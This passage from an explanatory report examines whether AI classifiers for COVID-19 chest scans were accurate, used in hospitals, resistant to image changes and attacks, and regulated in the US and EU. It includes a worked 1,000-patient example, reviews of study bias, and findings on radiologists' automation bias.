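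In triage, the PCR test eventually corrects most errors, so the harm depends on how quickly the laboratory returns results. In screening, errors go uncorrected unless everyone also has a PCR test, in which case the scan adds little.

A false positive can also delay treatment for the illness a patient has. Someone with an abnormal scan but no COVID-19 may have bacterial pneumonia or heart failure.

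### What radiologists' organisations advised

In March 2020, before most of the classifiers existed, the American College of Radiology (2020) recommended against using CT to screen for COVID-19 or as the first test to diagnose it. It advised hospitals to reserve CT for inpatients who had symptoms and a specific clinical reason for a scan.

One reason was that a normal CT scan doesn't rule out infection, and an abnormal one could come from influenza, which was much more common than COVID-19 in the United States at the time. The other was infection control. After an infected patient's scan, the room may have to stay empty for about an hour while the ventilation clears the air. Waiting an hour after each of 1,000 scans would leave one scanner idle for a total of about 42 days.

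The College knew that some practices were already using CT to decide whom to test or admit, because tests were scarce. It urged caution and said that a normal scan should not discourage a patient from quarantining. Sending people home after a normal scan is therefore safe only if they still act as though they might be infected.

*ACR Recommendations for the use of Chest Radiography and Computed Tomography* (2020), on the US government patient safety site PSNet, notes that two early studies put the sensitivity of chest CT as high as 97%. Better studies found 67% to 93% among patients with viral pneumonia. Including people whose infection hasn't reached the lungs would lower the figure further, and a classifier is unlikely to find signs that aren't in the scan.

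The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest imaging specialists, published advice in April 2020. According to Medical Xpress (2020), its panel rated 14 questions across scenarios that differed in patients' risk factors, local conditions and available resources. The panel concluded that imaging is not routinely indicated to screen people without symptoms.

### An example with 1,000 patients

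Suppose a hospital uses a classifier on 1,000 people, of whom 100 are infected. The CT classifiers in *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack* correctly labelled 60 of 70 COVID-19 images and 66 of 80 others. At those rates:

- infected people found = 100 × 60/70 ≈ 86
- infected people missed ≈ 14
- uninfected people cleared = 900 × 66/80 ≈ 742
- false alarms ≈ 158

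The software flags about 243 people, and only 35% of them have the virus. If the hospital is short of single rooms and puts everyone flagged on one ward, nearly two thirds of the patients there will have arrived uninfected. About 1 in 53 of the 757 people the software clears is infected.

Now suppose the sensitivity falls by 10 percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured such a loss for a COVID-19 CT classifier, but the assumption isn't extreme, since thick slices lowered the sensitivity of Soliman's lung nodule detector by almost twice as much. The table also shows the effect of an equal loss of specificity.

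| | Infected people missed | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are infected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 14 | 158 | 35% | 82.8% |
| Sensitivity 10 points lower | 24 | 158 | 32% | 81.8% |
| Specificity 10 points lower | 14 | 248 | 26% | 73.8% |

With lower sensitivity, the classifier misses 70% more infected people, but its accuracy falls by only one percentage point because most of the patients are uninfected. The hospital would have trouble noticing the change from the number of people flagged, which falls from about 243 to 233 per 1,000, because chance alone typically moves that number by about 14 from one group of 1,000 to the next. The hospital could detect the change only by comparing the classifier's results with PCR results.

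Widespread false positives are easier to spot than missed cases. If the software flagged nearly everyone, as the X-ray networks did under Hirano and colleagues' strongest patterns, the hospital would soon stop trusting it.

The results in this example also depend on how common the infection is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were infected, the same classifier would find about 9 of them and wrongly flag 173 others, so fewer than 1 in 20 flagged people would have the virus. In the classifiers' own test set, where 47% of the images showed COVID-19, 81% of the positive results were correct. A hospital that expected the same figure in its emergency department would greatly overestimate how many flagged patients were infected if infection were this rare there.

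These numbers are uncertain even when the images are unchanged. The test included only 70 COVID-19 images, so the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, running from about 76% to 92%, or 8 to 24 missed people. The lower end is about 10 points below the measured sensitivity. The interval for specificity corresponds to about 96 to 245 false alarms.

The example also treats each person as one image, but a real scan has dozens or hundreds of slices, so a specificity measured on single images doesn't apply to whole patients. Suppose the software flagged a person whenever any of ten slices looked positive. If the errors on different slices were independent, only 0.825 to the power of 10, or 15%, of uninfected people would get a negative result. The true share would be higher because neighbouring slices look alike.

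For a hospital as a whole, ordinary changes to the images are probably a larger risk than deliberate attacks. The FGSM attack lowered VGG16's accuracy so far only because the researchers altered every test image. An attacker who changes one patient's scan causes one error, while a new scan protocol affects every patient scanned with it.

### Did hospitals use the classifiers?

*AI-assisted CT imaging analysis for COVID-19 screening* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) describes software that estimates the probability of infection from a CT scan. A team of more than 30 people in Beijing and Wuhan built the system and deployed it within four weeks. They trained it on 1,136 cases from five hospitals, 723 of them COVID-19. On a test set that included other lung diseases, it had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 92.2%. At those rates, it would miss about 3 infected people in the example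 and raise about 70 false alarms.

The software also ranked scans by probability so that doctors could deal with the most likely cases first, and the team reported that it cut doctors' detection time by 30% to 40%. Both accuracy figures come from a test set, so they don't measure how the system performed on patients who came in after installation or whether it changed their outcomes. Few such measurements have been published for COVID-19 CT classifiers.

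Clinicians could easily obtain a COVID-19 prediction tool. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a BMJ review updated as new papers appeared, had identified 208 newly developed models by July 2020. They used inputs such as symptoms, blood tests and images. Seventy-two were available for clinicians to use, most often as web calculators, and eight of those were software. The reviewers advised against routine use of any of the models until someone, ideally an independent group, had tested them on new patients.

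### How good were the studies?

Wynants and colleagues rated each model's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in a study make the model look better than it is. The July 2020 version of their review covers 232 models and tests of models, including 75 that diagnose COVID-19 from medical images, mostly CT or X-ray. They rated 226 at high risk and the risk of the other 6 as unclear.

The imaging studies had particular problems:

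- 73% collected their data with an inappropriate or unclear design, such as gathering COVID-19 patients and comparison patients separately.
- In 52%, it was often unclear whether the comparison patients were people with suspected COVID-19, who are the ones a hospital needs to sort.
- 24% did not define or determine COVID-19 in the same way for everyone.

Many papers also did not describe processing steps such as how the researchers cropped the images. Without these details, nobody can tell how a small change to a scan will affect the network's input. Only one imaging model had a calibration plot, which shows whether, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% probability of infection are infected. The reviewers picked out two models as promising, neither of which was an image classifier.

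In a review for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Roberts and colleagues (2021) looked only at imaging. According to the University of Cambridge, which led the work, they found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020. An initial screening left 415, and a quality check left 62. None of the models in those 62 papers was of potential clinical use, even though the weakest papers had already been excluded.

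Their reasons overlap with the weaknesses of the public CT datasets. Some studies trained and tested on the same data. Others relied on what the team calls "Frankenstein datasets", public collections that people had merged and altered until nobody could reproduce the original results. Several took their COVID-19 images from adults and their other images from children, so a network could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Many research teams had no radiologists or clinicians.

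*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that X-ray models trained in the usual way owed most of their performance to shortcuts, or cues unrelated to the disease. This was partly because their positive and negative images came from separate datasets, as they do in COVID-CT. According to the paper, a test on outside data may not expose the problem, since the same shortcut can be present there too.

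The reviews cover papers from 2020, not later and more careful work, and they didn't measure robustness to small changes. But they do affect how to interpret the robustness experiments, because many of those attacked the same kind of classifier. If a network has learned to tell two image collections apart, showing that a tiny change breaks it reveals little about a classifier fit for hospital use.

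### What became of the classifiers

In the final version of their review, from 2022, Wynants and colleagues stopped assessing diagnostic models because tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. Their count of diagnostic imaging models remained at 75. They still assessed models that predict how ill a patient will become, and judged 29 of those 606 to be at low risk of bias.

As of 2026, hospitals have little reason to use a CT classifier to find out who has COVID-19, because a PCR or antigen test detects the virus more directly, without radiation or the use of a scanner. COVID-19 scans are still useful to researchers for testing new methods. Other groups, such as Di Piazza and colleagues, work on networks that detect many chest abnormalities at once. Laboratory tests can't replace those networks for every use, so it still matters in practice who catches their errors.

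### Would a radiologist catch the error?

A radiologist almost certainly would not see a change smaller than scanner noise, but could still see the lesions. If the software labels a scan normal even though ground-glass opacities cover the lower lobes, a radiologist who reads the scan carefully can overrule the result without knowing why it was wrong.

A radiologist's review protects less well against false alarms. The radiologist can overrule a COVID-19 label on a clear lung, but if the patient has another viral pneumonia, CT can't show which virus caused it, so the wrong label looks reasonable.

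In the 1,000-patient example, a hospital might save time by having radiologists read only the 243 scans that the software flags. They could correct some of the 158 false alarms, but they would never see the 14 missed cases. To find those, they would have to read the other 757 scans too, so the software would save no reading time. It could still put urgent scans at the front of the queue.

Even when a radiologist reads every scan, the software's answer can influence the reading through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, using breast X-rays, not CT. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

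| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The rating scale has several neighbouring categories, so a wrong choice was often less serious than missing a disease. A radiologist may also find a large patch of consolidation harder to ignore than a subtle difference between two grades of suspicion. The result is more worrying for faint ground glass in mild COVID-19, which may be easier to overlook.

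If radiologists found 80% of the 14 missed cases when reading without software, but only 45% after the software had called the scans normal, they would catch about 11 of these patients without the software and 6 with it. These percentages are assumptions based on the mammography results, and nobody has measured them for COVID-19 CT.

Radiologists could reduce the bias by recording an opinion before the software shows its answer. This takes longer and loses the time that sorting the scans first would save. It also doesn't protect against tampering like CT-GAN's, which alters the anatomy shown in the scan. If an insurer's software processes a claim automatically, there may be no radiologist to disagree with it.

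### What US regulators require

In the United States, software that analyses scans to diagnose or sort patients is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Most imaging software reaches the market after its maker shows that it is as safe and effective as an earlier device. The FDA has a separate category for software that sorts scans by urgency. This software may alert doctors to an urgent scan but may not remove any scan from the normal reading queue. If it misses an urgent scan, the scan keeps its usual place in the queue and someone still reads it.

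The binding security requirements come from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Manufacturers must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, supply updates and patches, and list the product's software components. These requirements address ways attackers could get into the system, such as an unpatched server, but don't set a minimum accuracy on adversarial images.

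The FDA has addressed such images more directly in guidance, which doesn't bind manufacturers. Its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices lists threats that manufacturers should consider, including model evasion, in which someone crafts inputs to make a model err, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. Under the draft, manufacturers should also provide evidence of how a device performs across the patients and equipment it will be used with, which is relevant to scanner noise and scan settings.

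### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include a noisy scan or an unfamiliar kernel. Providers must also take measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as adversarial examples.

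Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Neither article gives a number or specifies how strong an attack the system must withstand, so a provider could test against a weak one. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites this delay as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

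Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. For AI in medical devices, Articles 14 and 15 now apply from 2 August 2028. A classifier on the market by then falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, which could affect some publicly run hospitals.

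As of December 2026, makers of CT software used in EU hospitals do not yet have to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act. Their current duties come mainly from the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied to new devices since May 2021. It requires manufacturers to design software for repeatable and reliable performance, and to follow the state of the art in testing and information security. These requirements can reasonably cover noise and scan settings, although the regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples. The AI Act already requires organisations that use AI systems, including hospitals, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. For a radiology department, that could sensibly include training on automation bias.

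The 2028 date may not be the last change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of regulated products, which according to Hogan Lovells would exempt them from nearly all of the Act. The 2026 amendments moved only machinery, but they let the Commission limit particular requirements where another EU law already gives equivalent protection.

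The Parliament is still considering the proposal on medical devices. On 3 December 2026 its health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee wants the Commission to write rules for AI devices instead, and hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The Council of the EU (2026) expected the Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, manufacturers can't be sure whether they will have to defend a CT classifier against adversarial images under Article 15, under a new rule for medical devices, or only under their current general security duties.
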